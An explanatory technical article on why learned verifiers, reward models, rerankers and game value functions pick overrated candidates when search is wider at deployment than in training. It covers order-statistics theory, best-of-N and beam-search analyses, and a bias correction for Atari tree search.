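# Why Learned Value Models Fail When Search Is Wider at Deployment Than in Training

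## What a value model does in a search, and what breadth means

A value model is a learned function that scores candidates so that a search can keep the best-scored ones and drop the rest. A candidate may be a position in a game, a half-finished solution, a complete answer, or a document that might answer a query. Language model researchers call these functions verifiers or reward models, and document retrieval researchers call them rerankers. The score stands in for the candidate's true quality, which is how good it is by an independent standard such as a known correct answer, a game score or a human judgement of relevance. A search usually can't consult that standard while it runs, so it needs the value model.

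If one attempt at a task often fails, a system can make many attempts and use the value model to choose among them. More attempts often improve the result. But developers train a value model on candidates from a particular process, then use it in searches that score many more candidates, or different ones. In these searches, the chosen candidate is more likely to be one whose score is too high, and the true quality of the output can stall or fall.

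### A model that scores draft solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) describes a method that later work has largely kept. It uses GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Tina buys three twelve-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, and the solver must find how many are left.

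To build the value model, they first fine-tuned a language model, the generator, on worked solutions. They then used it to produce 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems, which gave about 750,000 solutions. A solution was labelled correct if its final answer matched the reference answer. They trained another language model, the verifier, on these labelled solutions. It takes a problem and a solution and outputs the probability that the solution is correct. They stopped training the generator after two passes through the data because longer training made its solutions to any one problem too similar.

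The labels are easy to produce but sometimes wrong. Cobbe and colleagues note that a solution can reach the right number through flawed reasoning and still count as correct. The opposite error occurs in the problem about Tina's party, where the six guests drink 22 sodas, which leaves 14, but the reference solution adds a stray 3 and arrives at 11. A sound solution would therefore be labeled "incorrect". The paper estimates that fewer than 2 percent of the problems contain serious errors. The verifier thus learns to predict agreement with the answer key, which is close to true quality but not identical to it.

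Later recipes vary how many solutions are sampled and how they are checked. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) trains a verifier on 16 solutions per question, which the generator samples the same way it will at deployment. *HSRM* (2026) samples 64 solutions per training problem and checks the answers first with symbolic rules, then with a language model that judges the cases the rules did not settle. The judge changed 7,650 labels from incorrect to correct and 138 the other way, mostly because strict rules miss correct answers in unusual notation.

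Some searches need scores for partial solutions. The GSM8K verifier can supply them, since it outputs a probability after every token (a word or a piece of one). A process reward model scores each step of a written solution. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, trained theirs without human labels. They had the generator complete the solution several times from each step and estimated the step's value from the results. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, note that a partial solution's score might mean either the probability that the solution will reach the right answer or the probability that the latest step is correct. A correct step that doesn't help solve the problem should get a low score under the first meaning but a high score under the second.

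In the basic recipe, the verifier is trained on each solution separately to minimize the average error, and training doesn't involve choosing the best solution. But the search uses only the top-ranked solutions, so a verifier with a small average error can still be badly wrong about the ones the search returns.

### Four kinds of search and how to count their breadth

Search breadth is the number of candidates that the value model scores before the search makes a choice. This number is easy to get wrong for some procedures.

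In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete solutions independently and the search returns the one that the value model scores highest. *V-STaR* (2024) uses the same procedure under the name best-of-k. Snell and colleagues use a weighted variant, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Breadth is N in both versions. A larger N is appealing because it can raise coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the N solutions is correct, and cannot lower it. But best-of-N returns only one solution, so the value model still has to identify a correct one.

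Beam search builds solutions step by step. The value model scores a set of partial solutions, the search keeps the best few, the generator writes several continuations of each, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Breadth is the number of partial solutions scored at one step. Papers use the more usual term, "beam width", for different quantities. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), Dalal, Hallak and colleagues use it for the number of partial solutions kept. They draw the same number of continuations from each, so a width of 4 gives 16 scored candidates per step. Snell and colleagues use it for the number of continuations per kept solution. With a width of 4 and their largest budget, the value model scores 256 candidates at each step and the search keeps 64. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses separate symbols for the number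 kept, the samples per kept solution and the total number of samples, which seems safer. Any comparison should also include the number of steps, because beam search selects candidates again at each one, up to 24 times in the set-up of Dalal and colleagues and up to 40 in that of Snell and colleagues.

Tree search works on sequences of actions. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) studies a version that starts from the current state of a video game and tries every available action, then every action from each resulting state, and so on to a fixed depth. The value model scores the leaves, which are the states where the branches end. The agent then takes the first action of the branch with the best total, which combines the rewards along the way with the value at the leaf. Breadth is the number of leaves. With four actions, a depth of 1 gives 4 leaves, a depth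 of 3 gives 64 and a depth of 6 gives 4,096, so in a full tree a deeper search is also a wider one. But in the lookahead search of Snell and colleagues, the generator writes a few steps ahead before the value model scores a candidate, which takes extra samples without changing the number of scores per choice.

In reranking, a fast retriever searches a collection of existing documents and returns a ranked list. A slower model, the reranker, then rescores the top of that list by reading the query and each document together. Breadth is the number of documents rescored. Huo, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Re-Ranking Depth*, call it re-ranking depth and note that systems commonly use the same depth for all queries. According to Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, 100 or 1,000 documents is typical.

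Training breadth and deployment breadth are this count in training and at deployment. For a verifier, training breadth is the number of solutions per problem that its training examples came from. Cobbe and colleagues used 100 in training and usually 100 at test time. The *HSRM* verifier had 64 in training and 8 at selection, so search can also be narrower at deployment than in training, a mismatch that looks harmless.

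For a reranker, breadth in training involves both the number of documents in each training group and the depth of the pool they are drawn from. Gao, Dai and Callan (2021), in *Rethink Training of BERT Rerankers in Multi-Stage Retrieval Pipeline*, trained on groups of one relevant document and a few non-relevant ones. They drew the non-relevant ones from the retriever's top 100, a depth chosen to resemble the depth in use. Although each group is small, the pool determines the kinds of document in the training data. Group size also matters when a reranker reads many documents at once and compares them, because a longer list changes the model's input as well as the number of scores. *ListConRanker* (2025) works this way. Memory limits held it to about 20 passages per query in training, while one of its test sets has about 1,000 per query.

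### Familiar and unfamiliar candidates

The training distribution of a value model is the mix of inputs its training examples came from, including how often each kind occurred. For the GSM8K verifier, the mix consists of solutions to grade-school math problems written by one generator, sampled at one level of randomness. An input is out of distribution to the degree that its kind was rare or absent in that mix. The verifier's score doesn't show whether a solution is out of distribution. The verifier outputs a probability for a bizarre solution just as it does for an ordinary one, even though training did little or nothing to make that probability accurate for the bizarre one.

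Researchers apply the term to both problems and candidates. Yu and colleagues train on the four easier levels of a competition-mathematics benchmark and test on the hardest, so the problems are unfamiliar. Snell and colleagues got poor results with a public set of human-labelled solution steps. They suspected a mismatch in the candidates, because GPT-4 had written those solutions and their own generator was a PaLM 2 model. Widening a search does not change the problem, so any unfamiliarity it adds is in the candidates.

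### How a wider search changes the candidates

Raising N in best-of-N means drawing more solutions from the same generator. The thousandth solution is as likely as the first to be correct and to resemble the training data, but a larger N makes rare solutions more likely to appear. Suppose one solution in a thousand has a flaw that makes the verifier badly overrate it. A search over 100 solutions has roughly a 10 percent chance of containing one, while a search over 10,000 will almost certainly contain several. At that rate, the verifier's 750,000 training solutions include about 750 with the flaw, so it has had some training on them. But a flaw that occurs once in a million draws may well be absent from the training data, and a wide enough search over enough problems will eventually produce it. The size of the training set therefore limits how many solutions can be drawn before unfamiliar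 kinds appear.

Tree search and beam search can reach states unlike those in training much sooner. Near the end of training, a game-playing agent picks the same action in a given situation almost every time, and its value model learns mainly from the states that follow that action. A full tree expands the other actions too. Hallak and colleagues observe that the program then scores states that rarely occurred in training, starting at the first level of the tree.

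In beam search, the drift comes from repeated selection. Suppose a verifier gives slightly too much credit to solutions that restate the question at length. In best-of-N, such solutions remain as common among the candidates as the generator makes them. In beam search, more of them are kept in the first selection, and their continuations become the next candidates. After a few rounds, most of the drafts may restate the question at length, though the generator alone would seldom write such drafts. The scores also change in meaning, because the process reward model of Snell and colleagues estimates how a solution will turn out if the generator continues unaided, whereas beam search selects among the generator's continuations at every step.

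Taking more documents from a retrieved list also changes the mix of candidates. The retriever has sorted the documents, so those at rank 3,000 are on average less relevant than those at rank 30, and extra breadth mostly adds worse candidates. (In best-of-N, the extra candidates are as good on average as the first ones.) Lower-ranked documents also differ in kind from those near the top, which tend to share words and subject with the query. A reranker learns to make fine distinctions among the top documents. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system for matching claims to scientific papers in which the retriever must separate the right paper from the entire collection, while the reranker is trained only on documents the retriever returned. Such a reranker may have had no training examples of documents on unrelated subjects, even though these look like easy cases to a person.

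### Selection effect and input shift

One of two things that can go wrong in these searches is the selection effect, the tendency of the highest of many noisy scores to be an overestimate. It occurs even if every candidate resembles the training data. Suppose the search generates 100 wrong solutions to the soda problem, all of which should score 0.2. The verifier's scores scatter around 0.2 and are right on average, but the search returns the solution with the highest score, which is therefore too high. Dalal and colleagues make the same point with a model in which all candidates have equally noisy scores and taking the maximum of several draws introduces a bias that a single draw doesn't have. The overestimate grows with breadth, but it doesn't by itself make the choice a bad one, since the top-scored solution may still be the best available.

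Input shift means that the search produces candidates that differ in kind from those the value model was trained on. The model may then score individual candidates wrongly before any selection takes place. These errors can do harm even if the scores aren't too high on average. Hallak and colleagues assume in their analysis only that scores for unfamiliar states are more scattered. More scattered scores include more of the extreme values, so unfamiliar states get the highest score more often than they should. Input shift therefore worsens the selection effect, and a deep tree or a long document list will usually involve both. Plain best-of-N with the original generator comes closest to a pure selection effect.

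A remedy for input shift can be useless against the selection effect, and vice versa. Under input shift, the value model lacks examples of the kinds of candidates the wider search produces, so the developer can collect some, label them and retrain. If the selection effect is the only problem, the training data isn't missing any kind of candidate. More data may still help by making the scores less noisy. Otherwise, the developer has to weaken the selection by scoring fewer candidates or relying less on the single highest score.

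Correcting the scores also works differently in tree search and best-of-N. When every candidate's score is equally uncertain, subtracting the expected inflation from all of them makes the winner's score more accurate but doesn't change which candidate wins. A correction can change the choice only if it treats candidates differently, which requires some sign of which scores are less reliable. In their tree search, Hallak and colleagues use the first action the trained agent would have taken as this sign, and penalize only the branches that start with a different action. In best-of-N, the same generator produces all the solutions in the same way, so their origin doesn't show which scores are less reliable.

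## Why a wider search selects overestimated candidates

A candidate's score can be written as its true quality plus an error, $s = q + \varepsilon$. A value model usually gives the same text the same score, so the error varies from one candidate to another, not between readings of the same candidate. A search that keeps the highest score favours both high quality and large positive errors, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone. The harm depends on how quickly the largest error grows as the search widens, and on whether the large errors fall on good candidates or bad ones.

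### How fast the largest error grows

Suppose n candidates all have the same true quality, and the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The top score then exceeds the true quality by the largest of the n errors.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution of that largest error from the fact that it lies below some value x only if all n errors do. If one error lies below x with probability F(x), all n do with probability $F(x)^n$. For errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is

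$$m_n = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the Gaussian density and Φ the probability of falling below x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives this integral in a more general form, for the candidate at any rank. It has to be evaluated numerically, but Chen and Tyler (1999) found a good shortcut, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5264^{1/n})$. The maximum is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.77 for 16 and 2.34 for 64. Multiplying by σ gives the expected overestimate.

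A rough argument explains the growth. The chance that a Gaussian error exceeds x shrinks roughly like $\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$, so among n candidates about $n\exp(-x^2/2\sigma^2)$ exceed it. The largest error should lie near the x at which this number falls to one, which is

$$x = \sigma\sqrt{2\log n},$$

with log the natural logarithm. The same expression is a strict ceiling on the expected maximum M. For any positive t, $e^{t\,E(M)}$ is at most the expected value of $e^{tM}$, which is at most the sum of the n separate expectations, $n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking logarithms gives $E(M) \le (\log n)/t + t\sigma^2/2$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\log n}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$.

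At practical search widths, the ceiling is well above the true value. For 64 candidates, the ceiling is 2.88σ and the true value is 2.34σ. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) includes the next term of the approximation, which lowers the estimate to 2.20σ, slightly below the true value. With or without that term, the estimate grows slowly with n. Doubling $\sqrt{2\log n}$ requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10 candidates to 10,000.

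An older statement of the selection effect comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. The proof doesn't need Gaussian errors. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate as the truly best option and at most as high a true value, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The truly best option's error averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

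Their examples also show that the overestimate shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the decision maker will pick an overestimated option. If the errors always agree, this happens 50 percent of the time, and the average overestimate is zero. So a verifier that overrates every solution to a problem by the same amount doesn't change which solution is chosen.

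A difference in true value helps as well. For three options with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the expected overestimate is 0.85 if all three are equally good. If their true values lie 1 apart, it falls to 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. At a spacing of 3 these figures are 0.07 and 98 percent. (The overestimates printed in the original article were too small because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction repaired.)

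*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the curse is an overly optimistic estimate, not a bad choice. A developer who reports the average verifier score of the selected solutions will overstate their quality, but the curse alone does not explain why their true quality would fall as the search gets wider.

### When the worse candidates have the larger errors

Suppose a search has one familiar candidate with a true quality of 0.6, which the value model scores correctly, and n unfamiliar candidates with a true quality of 0.4 each. The unfamiliar candidates' scores are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the best of these scores should be about $0.4 + 0.2\,m_n$. The search picks an unfamiliar candidate whenever at least one scores above 0.6, which requires an error of more than one standard deviation. Each unfamiliar candidate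 scores below 0.6 with probability 0.841, so the chance of picking an unfamiliar one is $1 - 0.841^n$.

| Unfamiliar candidates | Expected best unfamiliar score | Chance that the search picks one | Expected true quality of the choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.75 | 94% | 0.41 |
| 64 | 0.87 | over 99.9% | 0.40 |

As the search widens, the winning candidate's score rises while its quality falls, so someone who looked only at the scores would see steady improvement. By 64 candidates, the search almost never returns the best one.

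If the standard deviation is 0.05, a quarter of its earlier value, the expected best score among 64 unfamiliar candidates is only about 0.52. An unfamiliar candidate then needs an error of four standard deviations to beat the familiar one, and the chance that any of the 64 has such an error is about 0.2 percent. It would take roughly 22,000 unfamiliar candidates to reach the 50 percent chance that four candidates gave before, which is more than 5,000 times as many.

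Hallak, Dalal and colleagues first applied this kind of analysis to tree search in their 2021 study of Atari games. The example resembles a tree in which one branch follows the trained agent's usual action and the rest do not. But in the example, the worse candidates both have larger errors and grow in number while there is still only one good candidate. These two effects should be considered separately.

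### A limit on beam width and its test

In March 2026, Dalal and colleagues derived a limit on useful breadth from a model with only the second of these features. At each selection there is one correct candidate and n − 1 incorrect ones. The correct candidate's expected score is higher by a gap Δ. All scores, including the correct candidate's, carry independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ. The best incorrect score gets an expected boost of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ from being the highest of many, whereas the correct candidate is a single draw and gets none. The boost uses up the whole gap at

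$$n = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

They treat this as the largest useful number of candidates. Their beam search scores k² candidates per step at width k, so the largest useful width is the square root of that maximum, rounded down.

The limit depends strongly on the ratio of the gap to the noise. If the gap equals one standard deviation of the noise, the limit is between two and three candidates, which allows only a width of 1, meaning no search. A gap of two standard deviations allows a width of 2, a gap of three allows a width of 9 (91 candidates), and a gap of four allows a width of 54 (almost 3,000 candidates). Dalal and colleagues conclude that developers should improve the value model before they widen the beam, and the worked example above supports this.

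They tested on MR-BEN, a reasoning benchmark with 5,975 questions from ten domains, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at beam widths from 1 to 4. In some runs the score was perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model (lower is better). In the others, a process reward model produced the score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over domains.

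| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Whether a wider search is worth running can depend on the scorer. With the process reward model, Qwen gained 3.4 points from the wider search, Llama 6.2 and Mistral 8.9. With perplexity, Qwen stayed level, while Llama lost 5.4 points and Mistral lost 3.9.

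This is weaker evidence for the formula itself. With the process reward model, no downturn was observed. Accuracy was highest at width 4 for all three models, although Mistral's dipped from 50.8 at width 2 to 47.9 at width 3. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that finding the turning point would take wider beams. They also did not measure the gap or the noise, so the limits they report (a width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the process reward model) come from the accuracy curves that the formula is supposed to predict. The two losses are also uncertain. They are only about 1.5 and 1.2 times their standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, although a comparison matched by subject might be more precise.

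On one biology question, Mistral's search had 12 candidates at the second step and dropped the correct path for an incorrect one whose score was better by 0.009. The top two scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44 percent of the 2,770 biology selections. Choices that close are nearly arbitrary if the scores are noisy. Dalal and colleagues also looked at 25 questions that the model answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4, and the wider search always ended with the better score. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wider search also tends to find better scores on the questions where it helps.

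The larger problem is the model's assumption that one correct candidate is always present and only incorrect ones are added. Accuracy then falls from the first addition, so the limit marks roughly where the best incorrect score catches up with the correct one, not a peak in accuracy. A search at that point may still do very well. With a gap of three standard deviations and 91 candidates, the correct candidate wins about 69 percent of the time, while a random pick would find it about 1 percent of the time. The approximation overstates the boost, which makes the limit too low. The model also leaves out the gain in coverage, which in practice is most of the benefit of breadth.

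Dalal and colleagues call the assumption of a single correct candidate conservative, because additional correct ones usually make selection easier. In best-of-N, however, this assumption changes the result. If a generator solves a problem 20 percent of the time, 500 solutions contain about 100 correct ones, and the highest score among those 100 is inflated too.

### What best-of-N reads from the ranking

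Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-N, where the expected share of good candidates stays the same as N grows. They describe each candidate by its rank u among everything the generator might write for the same problem. A candidate with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90 percent of possible candidates. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of candidates at rank u. The expected true quality of the best-of-N choice is then

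$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $N u^{N-1}$ is the probability density of the best of N ranks. As in the earlier argument for the largest error, the best rank lies below u only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$, and the density is the derivative of that probability. With N = 1, every rank counts equally, and V is the generator's average quality. With N = 64, about 47 percent of the weight is on the top 1 percent of ranks. Gui and colleagues treat the identity as a standard result and build the rest of their analysis on it.

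In a hypothetical example, Q(u) = u for the bottom 99 percent of ranks, so a higher score there always means a better candidate, but quality is zero in the top 1 percent. This flaw lowers the average quality over all ranks only from 0.50 to 0.49, so an evaluation that averages over all candidates would barely detect it. Yet the average quality of the best-of-N choice rises to about 0.81 near N = 9, then falls to 0.51 at N = 64 and 0.08 at N = 256.

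The gain from one more candidate is

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = \int_0^1 u^N(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

A new candidate changes the search result only if it ranks above the current best. The factor $u^N(1-u)$ is the probability that the current best ranks below u and the new candidate ranks above it, in which case the search gains or loses the amount by which Q rises or falls at u. So if Q never falls, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, so does V, and once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. More generally, V can't have more turning points than Q.

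Only the ranking enters these formulas, so stretching or compressing the scores without changing their order makes no difference to the result.

### How the shape of the errors decides the outcome

Whether Q falls near the top depends on whether candidates with extreme scores are more or less likely to be good. Suppose 20 percent of candidates are good (worth 0.6), the rest are poor (worth 0.4), and all their scores have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 53 percent of the candidates that score 0.8 are good, rising to 75 percent at a score of 1.0 and 89 percent at 1.2. A poor candidate needs an error 0.2 larger than a good one to reach the same score, and under a Gaussian distribution, the larger error becomes less likely relative to the smaller one as the score rises. As N grows, the winner's score becomes more inflated, but the winner also becomes more likely to be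 good.

Gui and colleagues prove that increasing $N$ never makes best-of-N worse if true quality lies within a bounded range and the errors are Gaussian, independent of quality, and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. As $N$ grows, quality approaches the best level the generator can produce, but slowly. When quality varies continuously, the remaining shortfall typically shrinks in proportion to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log N}$.

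Laplace errors have a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian errors. Their probability falls by the same factor with every further unit, so the extra error that a poor candidate needs to outscore a good one never becomes relatively less likely. As the search widens, the quality of the selected candidate therefore levels off. For instance, if correct answers are worth 1 and incorrect ones 0, 20 percent of answers are correct, and the Laplace distribution has a scale of 0.5, the selected answer's chance of being correct never exceeds 65 percent, however wide the search.

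When errors are heavy-tailed, however, an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. Under Student's t distribution, a common model for data with outliers, an error of 101 is almost as likely as an error of 100. As N grows, the winner's expected quality therefore returns to the generator's average, though a moderate N does help. With half of the candidates correct, quality peaks at N = 11 for three degrees of freedom and at N = 22 to 24 for five (fewer degrees of freedom means heavier tails). The size of the errors hardly affects where the peak lies.

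Gui and colleagues simulated selection from up to 512 candidates at six levels of score accuracy. With Gaussian errors, the quality of the chosen candidate kept rising as candidates were added at all six levels, and with Laplace errors it never clearly declined. Student's t errors with six or fewer degrees of freedom caused a clear decline at every level. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall, so a rising curve does not prove that quality will keep rising. Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors mixed into Gaussian ones eventually brings quality back to the average, and making that share smaller only delays this.

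These results all assume that errors are equally large on good and bad candidates. In the earlier mix of 20 percent good and 80 percent poor candidates, the good ones might instead have errors with a standard deviation of only 0.05. About 57 percent of candidates scoring 0.65 would then be good. At a score of 0.8, only about 0.25 percent would be, because a good candidate needs an error of four standard deviations to score that high and a poor one needs only two. With this difference in error size, Gaussian errors are enough to make a wide search fail.

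Gui and colleagues show that if Gaussian errors are largest at one level of quality, the quality of the best-of-N choice converges to that level as N grows. If that level is below the generator's average, a wide enough search does worse than picking a candidate at random. They simulated six settings with larger errors on worse candidates and found clear declines in quality in four. In the worst case, quality fell 1.94 below its peak on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73, which put it below random choice. A failing value model could still have a rank accuracy of 0.83, so good overall ordering did not prevent the decline. Yano and colleagues reach the same condition for answers that are either correct or incorrect.

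A wider search therefore doesn't always lower the true quality of the selected candidate, although it inflates the winning score under all of these error distributions. In best-of-N, true quality falls only if high scores become worse evidence of quality near the top of the ranking, because errors are heavy-tailed or because worse candidates have larger errors. In other searches, widening can also add mostly bad candidates, as in a long list of retrieved documents, and quality can then fall even if errors are equally large for good and bad candidates. Dalal and colleagues' limit applies to this last case.

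A scorer with no information about correctness would choose at random and leave accuracy about where it was at width 1. If the losses for Llama and Mistral under perplexity scoring are real, perplexity probably favoured worse partial solutions, which equal noise around a positive gap would not explain. But the result isn't a direct test of the best-of-N theory, because beam search selects repeatedly rather than once. Gui and colleagues found that, in public collections of real candidates, failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation.

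### How far the output moves from the generator

The weights in the quantile identity also show how far best-of-N moves the output from what the generator would write unaided. A candidate at rank u is $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely to be the output of the search as to be a single draw. The usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the outputs of the search. The average of log u over those outputs is −1/N, which gives

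$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The distance is 0.64 for N = 4, 3.17 for N = 64 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. It grows roughly logarithmically with N.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is an upper bound, although many papers have quoted it as exact. If a generator can produce only two outputs, each half of the time, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to occur twice among the N draws, which is more plausible for long written solutions than for one-word answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently, along with bounds for other measures of distance.

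The distance doesn't show whether the output got better or worse. For a given generator and N, two value models that rank the candidates in opposite orders can produce the same distance. But the ratio used to compute it limits how common rare flaws can become. Since u is at most 1, best-of-N can't make any kind of output more than N times as likely as it was under the generator. If a flaw occurs in one of 100,000 solutions, it will occur in at most about 64 of 100,000 outputs of best-of-64, however much the value model overrates it.

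Repeated selection loosens this limit because the ratios multiply across steps. Keeping the best of 4 continuations at each of 24 steps allows a distance of up to about 15, while best-of-96, which scores the same number of candidates in a single selection, allows at most 3.6.

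## Recognising the failure in agents that plan actions

Video games allow an unusually clean test for this failure because the search can use the game's own emulator to compute the exact states and rewards that follow from every sequence of actions. Only the values at the leaves are estimates. If those estimates were also correct, search could not make an agent play worse.

Hallak and colleagues ran this test on published Rainbow agents, which learn Atari games by trial and error and reach superhuman scores. The agents had been trained on 50 million frames. Each agent's value model gives every action a in a state s a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. Without search, the agent takes the action with the highest number. Hallak and colleagues left the agents unchanged and added a full tree search. In many cases the scores fell, sometimes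 to the level of random play. The drop was largest at a depth of 1, and scores fell more in Frostbite than in any other game.

### What went wrong in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to stop a ball from falling off the screen. Hallak and colleagues show a frame in which the ball is dropping and the best action is to move left. The agent's own values are highest for that action. But the one-step search scores the four possible next states, and the state after a left move gets the lowest score. The search therefore selects a move to the right.

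The low score is reasonable, since the agent is about to lose and the value model was trained on many examples of that state. The state after a right move hardly ever occurred in training. Hallak and colleagues suggest that the scores of such states drift up towards the average and end up too high. So the search compares an accurate low score with three inaccurate ones that are closer to the average. This input shift is worse than their mathematical analysis allows for, because the analysis assumes that scores for unfamiliar states are correct on average.

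A single frame is weak evidence, so they also counted how often the one-step search chose the same action as the agent. The two agreed in 18 percent of states in Breakout and 1.96 percent in Frostbite. Both figures are below chance, since a random choice would agree 25 percent of the time in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6 percent in Frostbite, which has 18. Agreement can fall below chance when the scores of the actions the agent didn't choose are noisier. If all four actions in Breakout were equally good and the other three had scores 1.5 times as noisy, agreement would be about 20 percent. Some disagreement is harmless, since two actions can have the same effect, but a well-trained agent's choice should usually be better than the alternatives, so agreement should be well above chance.

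Hallak and colleagues also looked for a sign of the scoring errors themselves. They used the Bellman error, which compares two estimates of the same quantity. The first is Q(s, a), the value of an action before the agent takes it. The second becomes available one step later, when the reward r and the next state s′ are known:

$$\delta(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

where γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. For an accurate value model of the best possible play, the difference is zero in a deterministic game. Averaged over 200 episodes, the error for the agent's chosen action was 1.5 times lower than for the other actions in Breakout and 2 times lower in Frostbite.

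A practitioner can compute the Bellman error without knowing any true values, which makes it a useful warning sign. But it measures whether the value model's estimates are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. If the model overrates a state and its successor by similar amounts, the Bellman error is small.

### Why one step of look-ahead did the most damage

A deeper tree has more leaves, so its highest score should be more inflated. But the choice of action depends on how much more the other actions' scores are inflated than the score of the agent's own action. In a proof, Hallak and colleagues point out that at depth 1 the agent's action leads to a single leaf. Its score is not a maximum, so it isn't inflated, while the best score among the other actions is a maximum over A − 1 leaves, where A is the number of actions. At greater depths, both scores are maximums over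 many leaves.

That alone is not conclusive, because the other leaves are also noisier. The calculations in the table include this extra noise, for a game with four actions of equal true value. The one leaf that the agent would reach by its usual actions has a noise level of 1. In the first calculation, which uses Hallak and colleagues' simplification, a leaf has a noise level of 1.5 if its first action differs from the agent's usual one, and 1 otherwise. The 1.5 is the ratio of the Bellman errors in Breakout. In the second, a leaf has a noise level of 1.5 if any action in its sequence differs from the agent's usual one.

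| Depth | Leaves after the agent's action | Leaves after other actions | Extra inflation for other actions, if noise depends on the first action only | Extra inflation, if any departure adds noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1.41 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 16 | 48 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 64 | 192 | 1.75 | 0.59 |

If the noise depends only on the first action, the disadvantage of the agent's action grows with depth, whereas in the games it shrank. The second calculation fits the games better. From depth 2 on, the agent's own branch also contains unfamiliar states, because a full tree tries every action after the first step too. The leaves are then noisy in all branches, so the other actions' unfair advantage shrinks.

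Hallak and colleagues explain the pattern differently. The value at the leaf is multiplied by $\gamma^d$ at depth d, so its errors count for less in a deep tree, and the exact rewards along the way make up more of the total. The discount has little effect over four steps, because at a typical γ of 0.99 the leaf value keeps 96 percent of its weight. The exact rewards are a better explanation, since a deeper search can reach the point where the ball is lost and score it without a value model. They also cite a bound on the chance of a wrong choice, but they prove it for the corrected search described next, not for the plain search that failed.

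### A penalty for unfamiliar branches

The proposed remedy, Bellman-Corrected Tree Search, penalises every branch that starts with an action the agent would not have taken. It calculates the size of the penalty from the tree itself in four steps.

First, the search expands the tree by one step and computes the Bellman error of every available action. It records the error $\delta_o$ of the agent's usual action and the average error $\delta_e$ of the other actions.

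It then divides each error by √2 to get a noise level. This treats the estimates before and after one step as two measurements of the same quantity, for which the usual variance estimate is half the squared difference.

Next, it estimates how much more inflation the other branches get. With the approximation for the largest of many Gaussian errors, the difference comes to

$$B = \sqrt{\log A}\left(\delta_e\sqrt{d} - \delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\right) - \frac{\delta_e-\delta_o}{\sqrt 8}.$$

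Finally, the search subtracts $\gamma^d B$ from the total of each branch whose first action differs from the agent's usual one, then picks the branch with the highest corrected total. For four actions, a depth of 2, and errors of 1 and 1.5, B is 1.14. The search therefore switches from the usual action only if another branch's uncorrected total is higher by more than about 1.1 points of reward.

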